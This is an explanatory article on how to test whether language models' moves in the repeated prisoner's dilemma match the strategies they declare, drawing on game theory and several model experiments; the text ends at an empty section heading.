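# Testing whether language models follow the repeated-game strategies they declare

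## Repeated games, strategies and the histories they cover

In a repeated game, the same players play a game many times, knowing every move made in earlier rounds. Economists, biologists and philosophers use such games to study cooperation. More recently, researchers have had large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants, play them. Unlike most computer strategies, a language model can state in ordinary language how it will play, but its moves may not match its statement.

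Suppose a model declares that it will "cooperate unless betrayed twice", and then cooperates in all twenty rounds of a game with a partner who never betrays it. Its moves are consistent with the declared strategy, but also with always cooperating or with turning hostile at the first betrayal, because these strategies differ only after a betrayal. Whether the declaration was true depends on what the model would have done in situations that never arose. The declaration is also ambiguous, because the two betrayals might or might not have to be consecutive. A test therefore needs to specify exactly what those situations are and what a strategy prescribes in them.

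### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The usual game for this purpose is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor separately tempts to confess. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. A "betrayal" is a defection by the partner. The payoffs below come from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, and most later experiments have kept them. Each cell lists the player's own payoff first.

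| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so defecting is better whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, because it averages only 2.5 a round.

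In a repeated game, a player can respond to a defection by defecting in later rounds. But if both players know which round is the last, both should defect in that round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Defecting in the round before it then puts no future cooperation at risk, so both should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Researchers usually avoid this problem by making the end uncertain. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, ended some of their games with a probability of 5 per cent after each round, which gives an average length of twenty rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used ending probabilities of 10, 25 and 75 per cent.

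If both players know the maximum number of rounds, the backward induction argument applies again, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Payne and Alloui-Cros capped every match at thirty rounds, but their list of what each prompt contained includes the ending probability and not the cap. Whether the models knew the cap matters because, if a model defects in a round it knows to be the last, a tester cannot easily tell whether it was following its declared strategy or reasoning about the end of the game.

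### Histories and rules

A history is the record of both players' moves in all rounds so far. With the player's own move written first, (C,C), (C,D), (D,C) is a three-round history in which both players cooperated, then only the partner defected, then only the player defected. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^t possible histories after t rounds, which is 64 after three rounds, just over a million after ten, and about 1.1 trillion after twenty. Before the first round, the only history is the empty one. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) gives the 4^t count and the formal definitions.

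A rule, or strategy in game theory, is a complete plan that gives a move for every possible history. Singh and colleagues define it more generally, as giving a probability of cooperating after each history. Generous Tit-for-Tat, as Payne and Alloui-Cros programmed it, cooperates one time in ten after the other player defects. Most familiar rules are deterministic, meaning that every probability is either 0 or 1.

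A rule for a game of twenty rounds needs an entry for every possible history, from the empty history and the four histories of one round up to the histories of nineteen rounds. That comes to (4^20 − 1)/3, or roughly 367 billion entries, of which one play of the game uses twenty. The number of different rules grows even faster with the length of the game. There are 32 deterministic rules for a game of two rounds and 2,097,152 for a game of three.

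Game theorists count a strategy's entries even for histories that never occur in play, because two strategies can differ only in those entries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, against a partner who always defects, a player who also always defects makes the same moves as one who would cooperate if the partner had cooperated in, say, the fifteenth round. The two strategies differ, but they yield the same play and payoffs here. Unused entries can also explain the play that does occur. A partner may cooperate for a hundred rounds only because the player would punish a defection, even though the entry prescribing that punishment is never used.

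### Five standard rules

Five rules recur throughout the literature, and they serve as the usual rivals when someone wants to know which strategy a player is following.

Always Cooperate and Always Defect ignore the history. Tit-for-Tat, which won both of Axelrod's tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Grim cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Win-Stay Lose-Shift cooperates in the first round and afterwards cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. Equivalently, the player repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0, which gives the strategy its name.

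The next table lists the replies. Each column from the third on is for one possible outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move first.

| Rule | First round | After (C,C) | After (C,D) | After (D,C) | After (D,D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always Defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim | C | C, but D if the partner defected earlier | D | C, but D if the partner defected earlier | D |
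| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | C | C | D | D | C |

Grim is the only one of the five that can require a look further back than the last round.

### Rules as small machines

These rules treat vast numbers of histories alike, so nobody has to write out all 367 billion entries, which would be impossible anyway. Two histories can share a class if they lead to the same future play, and *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) treats each class as a state of a machine. A diagram of the machine has a circle for each state, labelled with the move the player makes there, and arrows showing which state comes next after each possible move by the partner.

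Tit-for-Tat needs two states, cooperate (C) and defect (D), and the player starts in C. After each round, the player moves to the state that matches the partner's last move. Grim has the same two states and the same start, but the player never leaves D after entering it. Win-Stay Lose-Shift can also be represented with two states.

| Rule | From C, if the partner cooperates | From C, if the partner defects | From D, if the partner cooperates | From D, if the partner defects |
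|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | stay in C | go to D | go to C | stay in D |
| Grim | stay in C | go to D | stay in D | stay in D |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | stay in C | go to D | stay in D | go to C |

All three machines start in the same state and have the same transitions out of C. They differ only in what happens once the player is in D, and a player whose partner always cooperates never reaches D.

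Murase and Baek (2019), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, describe a procedure for finding the smallest machine that plays a given rule. It starts with one state for every recent history the rule takes into account, then merges states that lead to the same future play. This reduces Tit-for-Tat from four states to two, and Tit-for-Two-Tats, which defects only when the partner defected in both of the last two rounds, from sixteen to three. Some rules have no finite machine. For example, a player who answers each defection with as many defections as the partner has made so far must keep a count that can grow without limit in a game with no fixed end.

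The small machines also rely on an unstated assumption that matters for testing, which is that the player always makes the move written in the circle. Their arrows therefore carry only the partner's move. As long as the assumption holds, the player's own moves add no information, since anyone who knows the rule and the partner's moves can work them out. For example, a player who follows Win-Stay Lose-Shift without a mistake cooperates exactly when the partner has defected an even number of times.

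The equivalence fails when the player makes a mistake. Suppose the player should cooperate but defects by accident while the partner cooperates. The two moves differ, so Win-Stay Lose-Shift as defined above prescribes D. In the two-state drawing, the partner's cooperation leaves the player in state C, which prescribes cooperation. Murase and Baek note this loss of information and add arrows for the player's erroneous moves to fix it. Win-Stay Lose-Shift therefore depends on the player's own last move as well as the partner's. Tit-for-Tat depends only on the partner's last move, Grim depends only on whether the partner has ever defected, and the two unconditional rules don't depend on any past moves.

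### On and off the cooperative path

The cooperative path is the history in which both players have cooperated in every round. There is one such history at each length, out of 1.1 trillion possible histories after twenty rounds. When two players who never defect first meet, they stay on this path for the whole game, so such players can't be told apart by their moves. In one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's matches, a Gemini model played a program running Win-Stay Lose-Shift. After the program had cooperated for six rounds, the model wrote that its partner was either an unconditional cooperator or a reciprocator such as Tit-for-Tat.

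An off-path history is one that would not arise if both players kept to their usual cooperative play. Play can leave the path in two ways, which need to be handled differently.

In the first, the partner defects and the player keeps following its own rule. A tester who controls the partner can make this happen in a live game, but without that control it may rarely happen. Payne and Alloui-Cros summarised each model by how often it cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, in the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending, two of the four figures are missing because the model never made a move after a round in which it had defected. It never defected first. In five of its 194 decisions it defected in response to a defection, but the match ended immediately each time.

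The other kind is the own-departure history, in which the record shows the player breaking its own rule, whether or not the partner has also defected. These histories are far more numerous. A deterministic rule fixes the player's move in every round and leaves only the partner's free, so only 2^t of the 4^t possible histories after t rounds are consistent with it. For a player of Tit-for-Tat, the 64 histories of three rounds consist of the cooperative path, seven histories produced by the partner's defections, and 56 own-departure histories. After twenty rounds, fewer than one history in a million is consistent with the rule. Which histories count as own departures depends on the rule. The record (C,D), (C,C) is consistent with Always Cooperate, but Tit-for-Tat requires the player to defect in the second round.

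In ordinary play, a player reaches an own-departure history, one in which it has broken its own rule, only by mistake, and informal descriptions of rules tend to be careless about such histories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* defines Grim twice, once in words (cooperate until the opponent has defected once, then defect for good) and once as a table that prescribes cooperation after (C,C) and defection after the other three outcomes. The two definitions are equivalent for a player who has kept to the rule, but they differ after the history (C,C), (D,C), in which the player has defected without provocation. The verbal definition prescribes cooperation, because the opponent has never defected, while the table prescribes defection. Similarly, four different tables of this kind all amount to Always Cooperate for a player whose first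 move is C. They differ only in what they prescribe after the player's own defection, and a player who starts with C and follows any of them never defects.

### What counts as a declaration

A declaration is a model's statement of how its moves will depend on what happens in the game. "I will cooperate again" is not a declaration, because it announces only one move, and neither is a guess about the partner's strategy. Some cases are less clear. Before the first round of a match, one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's Gemini models named Tit-for-Tat, described it correctly, and praised it as nice, retaliatory and forgiving. But it did so to justify opening with cooperation and never quite committed to copying the partner afterwards, so a tester would have to ask whether it would.

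Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasons their models wrote before each move helped determine that move, since the content of the reasons varied systematically with the moves. Even if they are right, this links each written reason only to the move that followed it. A declared rule covers much more, including histories the model has not yet encountered and may never encounter.

The test measures whether a model's moves match the strategy it declares, not whether that strategy is good. Tournaments measure how well strategies perform. Singh and colleagues, for example, entered language models against 240 established strategies and compared their results. A model that declares Always Defect and then defects in every round passes the test, though two such players will each earn 1 a round when they might have earned 3. If a model declares Grim and then forgives a defection, it fails, even if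 forgiving raises its score.

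## Why ordinary play cannot confirm a declared strategy

A model that declares Grim can depart from it by forgiving a defection, but it has no chance to do so if its partner never defects. The same problem arises for any declared rule under which the model cooperates until its partner defects.

### Rules that never defect first

Game theorists call a rule "nice" if it never defects first. Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat, Grim, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and Tit-for-Two-Tats are all nice. Two players who follow nice rules without mistakes never face a defection, so they cooperate for the whole game, whatever their rules prescribe after one.

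If both players follow nice rules and one switches to another nice rule, no move changes. Anything a tester could compute from the moves also stays the same, including the cooperation rate, the payoffs and how often a player cooperates after each outcome of the previous round. That last frequency can be measured only after mutual cooperation, because the other three outcomes never occur, and it is 1 under every nice rule.

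Machine learning does not solve this problem. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Huynh and colleagues, who trained classifiers to match a language model's moves to Tit-for-Tat, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, Always Cooperate or Always Defect. Against a partner who always cooperates, the first three strategies produce the same moves, so a classifier cannot distinguish them.

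A very large number of rules fit a cooperative record. Of the 2,097,152 deterministic rules for a three-round game, 262,144 prescribe cooperation whenever both players have cooperated so far. Most of these differ only after the player has broken its own rule, which a partner cannot cause. Even if a tester ignores those differences, there are 16 ways to respond to a partner's defections in three rounds. For ten rounds, the number of ways has 305 digits.

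Ordinary play tests a smaller share of a declared strategy as the game gets longer. Before the tenth round, the partner could have played any of 512 sequences of moves, and a cooperative game reveals the player's reply to only one of them.

### The likelihood of a cooperative record

Economists often infer rules from play with a method called strategy frequency estimation. They draw up a list of candidate rules and assume that each player follows one of them but makes the other move by mistake with some small probability, the slip rate, written ε. The likelihood of a player's record under a given rule is a product with one factor for each round:

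L(rule) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

T is the number of rounds. The factor for each round is 1 − ε if the player's move matches what the rule prescribes given the history so far, and ε otherwise. For a population, the method also assigns each rule a share. It averages each player's likelihoods under the rules, weighted by the shares, and multiplies these averages across players. It estimates the shares and the slip rate by maximizing this product.

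After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, all ten moves match both Grim and Always Cooperate, so each strategy has a likelihood of (1 − ε)^10, where ε is the slip rate. The ratio of the two likelihoods is 1 for any slip rate below 1. With a slip rate of 5 per cent, both likelihoods fall from about 0.60 after ten rounds to about 0.006 after a hundred, but their ratio stays at 1. A tester who thought Grim twice as likely as Always Cooperate before the game should still think so afterwards.

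The same ten rounds are strong evidence against Always Defect, which would cooperate only by a slip. With a 5 per cent slip rate, the record is about six trillion times more likely under Grim than under Always Defect. Ordinary play can therefore refute some declarations. If a model declares Always Defect and cooperates ten times, the declaration was almost certainly false. The same record from a model that declares Grim only excludes rules that would have defected by then.

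If a population only ever cooperated, the estimated shares of the nice rules would be arbitrary. A population of only Grim players would fit such data exactly as well as an equal mix of Grim and Always Cooperate. Software may still report a particular split, but that split would depend on where the search for the maximum started.

### Different replies, identical games

Pal and colleagues' experiment shows that language models can differ widely even when their cooperative play is identical. They studied Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. They called the two moves L and R and avoided the game's usual wording.

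In the main part of the experiment, the researchers asked the models for individual moves instead of having them play a game. Each prompt explained the payoffs, gave the moves that the model and the other agent had supposedly made in the previous round, and asked for a single letter without explanation. The researchers asked each model 50 times for its first-round move and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes. The table shows how many times each model cooperated, with the model's own supposed move first in each pair.

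| Model | First round | After (C,C) | After (C,D) | After (D,C) | After (D,D) | Nearest standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | roughly Win-Stay Lose-Shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | between Win-Stay Lose-Shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | roughly Generous Tit-for-Tat |

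A player following Forgiver defects only after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. It returns to cooperation after one round of punishment, even if the partner defected again in that round.

The researchers then had the models play each other, with one game for each of the 15 pairings, including each model against itself. They told the models that each game would last "at least 10 rounds" and showed them the full history before each move. Every model cooperated in every round of every game, for a total of 300 moves over ten rounds. Nobody could therefore tell from these games that GPT-4o had never cooperated after mutual defection in 50 trials, while Claude had cooperated in all 50. Even Gemini, which had defected in 9 of 50 first-round trials, cooperated in the first round of every game.

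In a second set of games, the researchers told the models that each game would last exactly ten rounds. Four models still cooperated throughout. In all its games, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. This shows that GPT-5 was not following a nice rule when it knew which round was last, but the game ended there, so the results don't show how any partner would have responded to the defection.

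### Showing the models one more round

Pal and colleagues also asked for moves after two-round histories, again 50 times each. The table gives the number of cooperative replies in the third round or later.

| Two rounds ago | Last round | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C,C) | (C,C) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| (C,D) | (C,C) | 0 | 47 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
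| (D,C) | (C,C) | 50 | 48 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| (D,D) | (C,C) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| (C,C) | (C,D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| (C,D) | (C,D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (D,C) | (C,D) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 46 | 50 |
| (D,D) | (C,D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| (C,C) | (D,C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 50 |
| (C,D) | (D,C) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| (D,C) | (D,C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| (D,D) | (D,C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 50 |
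| (C,C) | (D,D) | 50 | 29 | 4 | 48 | 50 |
| (C,D) | (D,D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 50 |
| (D,C) | (D,D) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 50 |
| (D,D) | (D,D) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 50 |

Some of the earlier labels no longer fit when the prompt shows a longer history. A Forgiver whose partner defects twice in a row would cooperate, then retaliate, then cooperate again. Claude cooperated in all 50 trials when the prompt showed only the (D,D) round, but defected in all 50 when it also showed the (C,D) round before it. Llama's response to a partner's defection also depended on the history. It cooperated in 13 of 50 trials when the prompt showed only the last round, in 3 when the defection came in the first round of the game, and in 38 when the defection followed a round of mutual cooperation.

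GPT-4o's replies match Grim at every two-round history that a player following Grim without mistakes could reach. But after (C,D) and then (C,C), GPT-4o cooperated 43 times out of 50, even though Grim defects forever after a partner's defection. A player following Grim without mistakes would never reach that history, because it would have defected in the second round. The one-round questions included only the latest round, so they could not test whether GPT-4o punishes a defection from an earlier round.

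### Moves without declarations

None of these models declared a rule. The prompts forbade explanations, and Pal and colleagues named the strategies afterwards. They generally counted a cooperation rate above one half as cooperation and a lower one as defection, but they applied this threshold flexibly. Gemini cooperated in 42 per cent of trials after mutual defection, yet they labelled its replies as roughly Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which prescribes cooperation there. Under a strict threshold, the label would have been Grim. "GPT-4o plays Grim" therefore summarises GPT-4o's replies to five questions, and those replies don't show whether GPT-4o would describe its own play that way. The GPT-5.2 experiment with stated rules (see "Scoring the moves") comes closer to addressing that question.

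Small changes to the prompt also changed the replies. Several of the changes in Llama's replies, for example, would have been invisible in ordinary play.

| Change to Llama's prompt | First round | After (C,C) | After (C,D) | After (D,C) | After (D,D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |
| A 1 per cent chance of ending after each round | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Play like a pro." | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
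| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Be a saint." | 50 | 50 | 0 | 49 | 50 |

In all five versions, Llama cooperated every time in the first round and after mutual cooperation. With a cooperative partner, Llama would therefore have appeared to play the same way whether the prompt asked it to outscore the other agent or to be a saint.

Other models changed in different ways. The instruction "Play like a pro" cut Claude's cooperation after (D,C) from 50 trials to 5 but did not change its replies on the cooperative path. When told to "Maximize your own number of points", Claude defected in every trial, which a tester would notice in the first round of any game. Mentioning a chance that the game would end had no effect on Claude, even at 50 per cent, but it moved GPT-4o from Grim towards Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

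Payoffs also affected GPT-4o's choices. In a separate set of trials, the researchers awarded 10 points for mutual cooperation and varied how much a player gained by defecting. GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection in 47 trials when that gain was 1 point, but in only 5 when it was 2 points. A declaration made under one prompt may therefore be false under another. If a tester changes the wording or the payoffs between the declaration and the moves, they can't tell whether the declaration was false or the model changed its rule.

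### Checking the method against people's own rules

To test whether strategy frequency estimation works, researchers need players whose rules they already know. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) obtained such rules from human subjects, who played for money in three phases.

In the first phase, people simply played. In the second, they also wrote a plan by answering five questions: what to do in the first round, and what to do after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They still chose their moves by hand, but after each match they saw what their plan would have done and could revise it. After 20 minutes, sometimes in the middle of a match, the third phase began, in which the computer made every move according to the plan. People also earned money in the third phase, so they had a reason to write a plan they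 wanted to follow.

In some sessions, people could instead choose from a menu that included rules with longer memories, such as Tit-for-Two-Tats. Writing plans seems to have changed play only slightly. Overall cooperation differed by at most about four percentage points from earlier sessions without plans, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Within the new sessions, cooperation rose significantly in one treatment, by about seven points.

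Dal Bó and Fréchette could then estimate the share of each rule from the moves people made by hand and compare those estimates with the plans. The table shows three of their treatments, for a sample in which all the plans came from a short list of rules. The treatments differed in the probability that a match continued after each round and in the payoff for mutual cooperation. Figures are percentages, and the fourth column is the total for the three nice rules.

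| Treatment | Always Cooperate | Tit-for-Tat | Grim | These three together | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation 1/2, payoff 48: plans | 4 | 22 | 42 | 68 | 29 |
| Continuation 1/2, payoff 48: estimated | 6 | 13 | 48 | 67 | 27 |
| Continuation 3/4, payoff 48: plans | 9 | 36 | 41 | 86 | 14 |
| Continuation 3/4, payoff 48: estimated | 17 | 13 | 56 | 86 | 15 |
| Continuation 9/10, payoff 32: plans | 2 | 50 | 22 | 74 | 18 |
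| Continuation 9/10, payoff 32: estimated | 9 | 50 | 11 | 70 | 23 |

The estimates for the three nice rules together are close to the plans in every treatment, but the split among them is less reliable. In the middle treatment, the estimated share of nice rules was 86 per cent, the same as in the plans, but the estimated share of Tit-for-Tat was 13 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in the plans. People in that treatment cooperated in 77 per cent of all rounds while their plans were on file, the highest rate of any main treatment.

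This is the error one would expect if cooperative play hides the differences between nice rules. This evidence is not conclusive, because matches in that treatment averaged only four rounds and people playing by hand did not always follow their plans.

A similar confusion appeared in a treatment where people cooperated in only 21 per cent of rounds. Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects first and then copies the partner, made up 13 per cent of the plans, and Always Defect made up 59 per cent. The estimates were 28 and 48 per cent, but these differences were within sampling error. Players following these two rules always defect when they meet, so their moves can't separate the rules either.

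The method can also give wrong estimates if the list of candidates omits a rule that people use. In the least cooperative treatment, 53 per cent of the full sample's plans were Always Defect and 36 per cent were rules not on the list, including Suspicious Tit-for-Tat. Using that list, the method estimated the share of Always Defect at 96 per cent.

In simulations, a player's strategy can be recovered from its play when every history eventually occurs. Dal Bó and Fréchette simulated a single player following Grim with a slip rate of 10 per cent, against an opponent who cooperated or defected at random with equal probability. The candidate strategies were Grim, Tit-for-Tat and Always Defect. As the number of matches grew, the estimated share of Grim approached its true value of 100 per cent. They call this a best case because play against a random opponent eventually produces every history.

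The method also gave estimates close to the truth in simulations that matched the size of the real experiment and paired simulated subjects with each other. Some of those simulated players defected first, so players following nice rules had defections to respond to. Language models that always cooperate with each other would have no defections to respond to.

### Filling the gap with assumptions

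When several strategies fit the same record of play, people may choose among them based on their own expectations. Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013), in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, gave people records of play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to build small machines that would reproduce the moves. When the researchers had designed the histories to separate rules, people identified unconditional, punishment and counting rules. When several rules fitted the data equally well, people tended to infer a punishment rule.

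Cusson and Engle-Warnick's subjects favoured punishment even without a declaration to influence them. A tester who reads a cooperative record after a model has declared Grim could easily make the same choice and mistake it for confirmation.

Game theory does not reliably break the tie, because people often choose rules that it would exclude. One could argue that a sensible player who cooperates must be ready to punish, since Always Cooperate invites exploitation. Formally, this argument requires subgame perfection, which means that a player's rule must be a best response to the partner's after every history, including those that never occur. But in Dal Bó and Fréchette's sessions with a 95 per cent chance of continuing, 72 per cent of subjects chose rules that do not belong to any symmetric subgame-perfect equilibrium in deterministic strategies.

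Language models do not reliably meet even the weaker requirement of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own rule. In games lasting 100 rounds on average, Pal and colleagues found that the rules they inferred for GPT-4o and Llama met this requirement when paired with copies of themselves, but the rules for the other three models did not. Assuming rationality would therefore lead to wrong predictions of many players' replies, and in any case it can't show which of several rational rules a model follows.

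### Why noise and occasional defections are not enough

In real play, players make mistakes and some partners occasionally defect, so a tester who collects enough games will get some off-path histories. Economists rely on this. In *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006) studied a trust game, in which one player decides whether to hand over money and the other decides whether to return a share or keep everything. They set the probability of continuing at 80 per cent, just above the 75 per cent needed for cooperation to be worthwhile, so that cooperation would be possible but difficult and the players' moves would vary.

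They also kept games to about five rounds on average. In much shorter games, players have too few chances to react to each other for an observer to identify their rules. Playing longer until something goes wrong also has a drawback, because players have more opportunity to change strategy or make mistakes over twenty or thirty rounds.

Ordinary play may very rarely produce the histories needed to test a particular declaration. Suppose a model declares that it will cooperate "unless betrayed twice", and the tester wants to know whether the model defects forever after any two defections by its partner or only after two in a row. These rules differ only if the partner defects in two rounds that are not adjacent and the game then continues. Suppose also that the partner intends to cooperate in all twenty rounds but defects by mistake 1 per cent of the time. The partner then never defects in 82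 per cent of games, and only about one game in 75 contains a round in which the two rules prescribe different moves. The tester would need to run about 3,700 games to collect 50 of these, the number of trials Pal and colleagues ran for each question.

A higher slip rate produces more defections, but few of them may follow a long period of cooperation. A partner who moves at random cooperates in all of the first ten rounds in only one game out of 1,024, so the tester would almost never see how the model responds to a defection after that much cooperation. The model could respond differently to an early defection. With Llama, one earlier round of mutual cooperation raised the number of trials in which it cooperated after a defection from 3 to 38.

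The model's own mistakes create a different problem. If a model declares Tit-for-Tat and then defects without provocation, every later history in that game includes its departure from the strategy, a case that an informal declaration may not cover. If the model instead cooperates once after the other player defects, the tester can't tell whether it made a mistake or follows a more forgiving rule than it declared. Repeating the same history would help separate the two explanations, but accidental defections seldom produce the same history twice.

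Averaging over the histories that occur in ordinary play can hide a rule. Suppose a model forgives the first defection in each game and punishes the second, and every partner defects exactly twice. The model then cooperates after half of the defections, as would a model that flips a coin after each one. Pal and colleagues make a related objection to Payne and Alloui-Cros's cooperation rates after each outcome of the previous round. Those models saw more than the previous round before each move, so each rate averages over many different histories and is not itself a rule. A tester who controls the partner can place the second defection in a chosen round of every game, but must first know exactly what the model has declared it will do there.

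## Getting the declaration and turning it into an exact rule

A tester can wait for a model to mention a rule, ask for one in free text, or have the model choose from a menu, fill in a table or write a program. The more freely the model can answer, the more work the tester has to do to turn the answer into an exact rule.

### Volunteered rules and free text

If the tester waits for the model to name a strategy unprompted, no question can suggest the answer. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 written reasons from their models. In one, Gemini cited Tit-for-Tat to justify cooperating in the first round, based on a mistaken expectation that the match would last four rounds. The match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the average length was 1.33 rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this error as evidence that the reasoning produced the move, because Gemini cooperated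 in only 2.2 per cent of its moves in that tournament and would probably have defected if it had calculated the length correctly.

If they are correct, the model might have dropped its declared strategy, Tit-for-Tat, as soon as it corrected the sum. The prompts included the earlier moves of a match but not the model's earlier reasoning, so in a second round the model would have had to choose its strategy again. Three in four matches ended after one round, so the model seldom had an opponent's move to copy.

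Volunteered rules are also often incomplete. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI systems could chat while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their messages before play, 51 per cent of the AI players stated Tit-for-Tat, 17 per cent stated Grim, and another 28 per cent said that their cooperation would depend on the partner's behaviour without saying how. Among the human players, 79 per cent stated no identifiable strategy.

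Asking directly for a strategy in free text gets more declarations, but someone still has to interpret them. Willis and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write strategies in ordinary language, then converted the texts into Python programs that played each other for 1,000 rounds. Whoever converts a text has to choose a reading wherever it is vague. If the tester then scores the model against the program, a wrong choice looks like the model breaking its declaration. One safeguard is to have two people or models convert the text independently, then run both programs on all 1,365 histories of up to five rounds. If the programs make different moves after any history, that points to something the text left open.

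### Menus, tables and programs

If a model picks its strategy from a menu, the tester doesn't have to interpret the declaration, because every option is already defined. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) compares the methods economists use to elicit strategies from human subjects. Menus are the easiest to explain and analyse, but the experimenter chooses the strategies in advance and shows the subjects which behaviours are possible. A model with no plan can still pick Grim from a list, and its choice may reflect how often Grim appeared in its training data.

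A menu should also define each strategy it names. Payne and Alloui-Cros included a program called Prober, which opens with cooperate, defect, cooperate. They note that it is sometimes called Tit for Two Tats. The usual Tit for Two Tats never defects first, so a model's choice of that name alone could refer to either strategy.

With a table, the tester lists the histories and the model fills in a move for each. This avoids suggesting whole strategies to the model, but it limits how many past rounds a rule can use. A table that covers only the last round has five entries, including one for the first round. It can't express "cooperate unless betrayed twice" under any reading, because the model must cooperate after the first betrayal and defect after the second, and the table has only one entry for (C,D). *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) points out that two rounds of memory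 require 16 entries. The opening rounds add five more, and a three-round table needs 85 in total.

Program code is exact, and the tester can run it on any history, but it may not describe how the model plays without a program. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) describes a model that could not play rock, paper, scissors with the equal probabilities that game theory recommends, but easily wrote a program that did. The wording of the request also matters. A prompt in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) asks for "a winning strategy" for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is a different question from how the model itself would play. The programs in that experiment could also read the opponent's source code. A program whose moves depend on that code is not a rule in the sense needed here, because a rule's moves depend only on the history.

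### Four readings of "betrayed twice"

The declaration "cooperate unless betrayed twice" has at least four readings.

- **Tit-for-Two-Tats:** defect only when the partner defected in both of the last two rounds.
- **Two strikes in total:** defect forever once the partner has defected twice, in any rounds.
- **Two strikes in a row:** defect forever once the partner has defected in two consecutive rounds.
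- **Two strikes and a fresh count:** defect for one round once the partner has defected twice, in any rounds, then cooperate and start counting again from zero.

Each of the four readings is a machine with three states. The player cooperates in the states "clear" and "warned" and defects in "punishing". In every machine, the player starts in clear and stays there while the partner cooperates. If the partner defects, the player moves from clear to warned, or from warned to punishing. The machines differ in their other transitions.

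| Reading | From warned, if the partner cooperates | From punishing, if the partner cooperates | From punishing, if the partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Two-Tats | go to clear | go to clear | stay in punishing |
| Two strikes in total | stay in warned | stay in punishing | stay in punishing |
| Two strikes in a row | go to clear | stay in punishing | stay in punishing |
| Two strikes and a fresh count | stay in warned | go to clear | go to clear |

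The machines differ on whether a cooperative round cancels the first betrayal and on what ends the punishment. The first question has two answers and the second has three (one round, the partner's next cooperation, or never), which gives six rules, two more than the machines cover. One of the two is to punish for a single round after two consecutive betrayals. The fresh count also leaves a choice open, because the partner may defect during the punishing round. The table ignores that defection, but a model could reasonably treat it as the first betrayal of the new count, and the last arrow would then lead to the warned state.

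### An interface that forces exact answers

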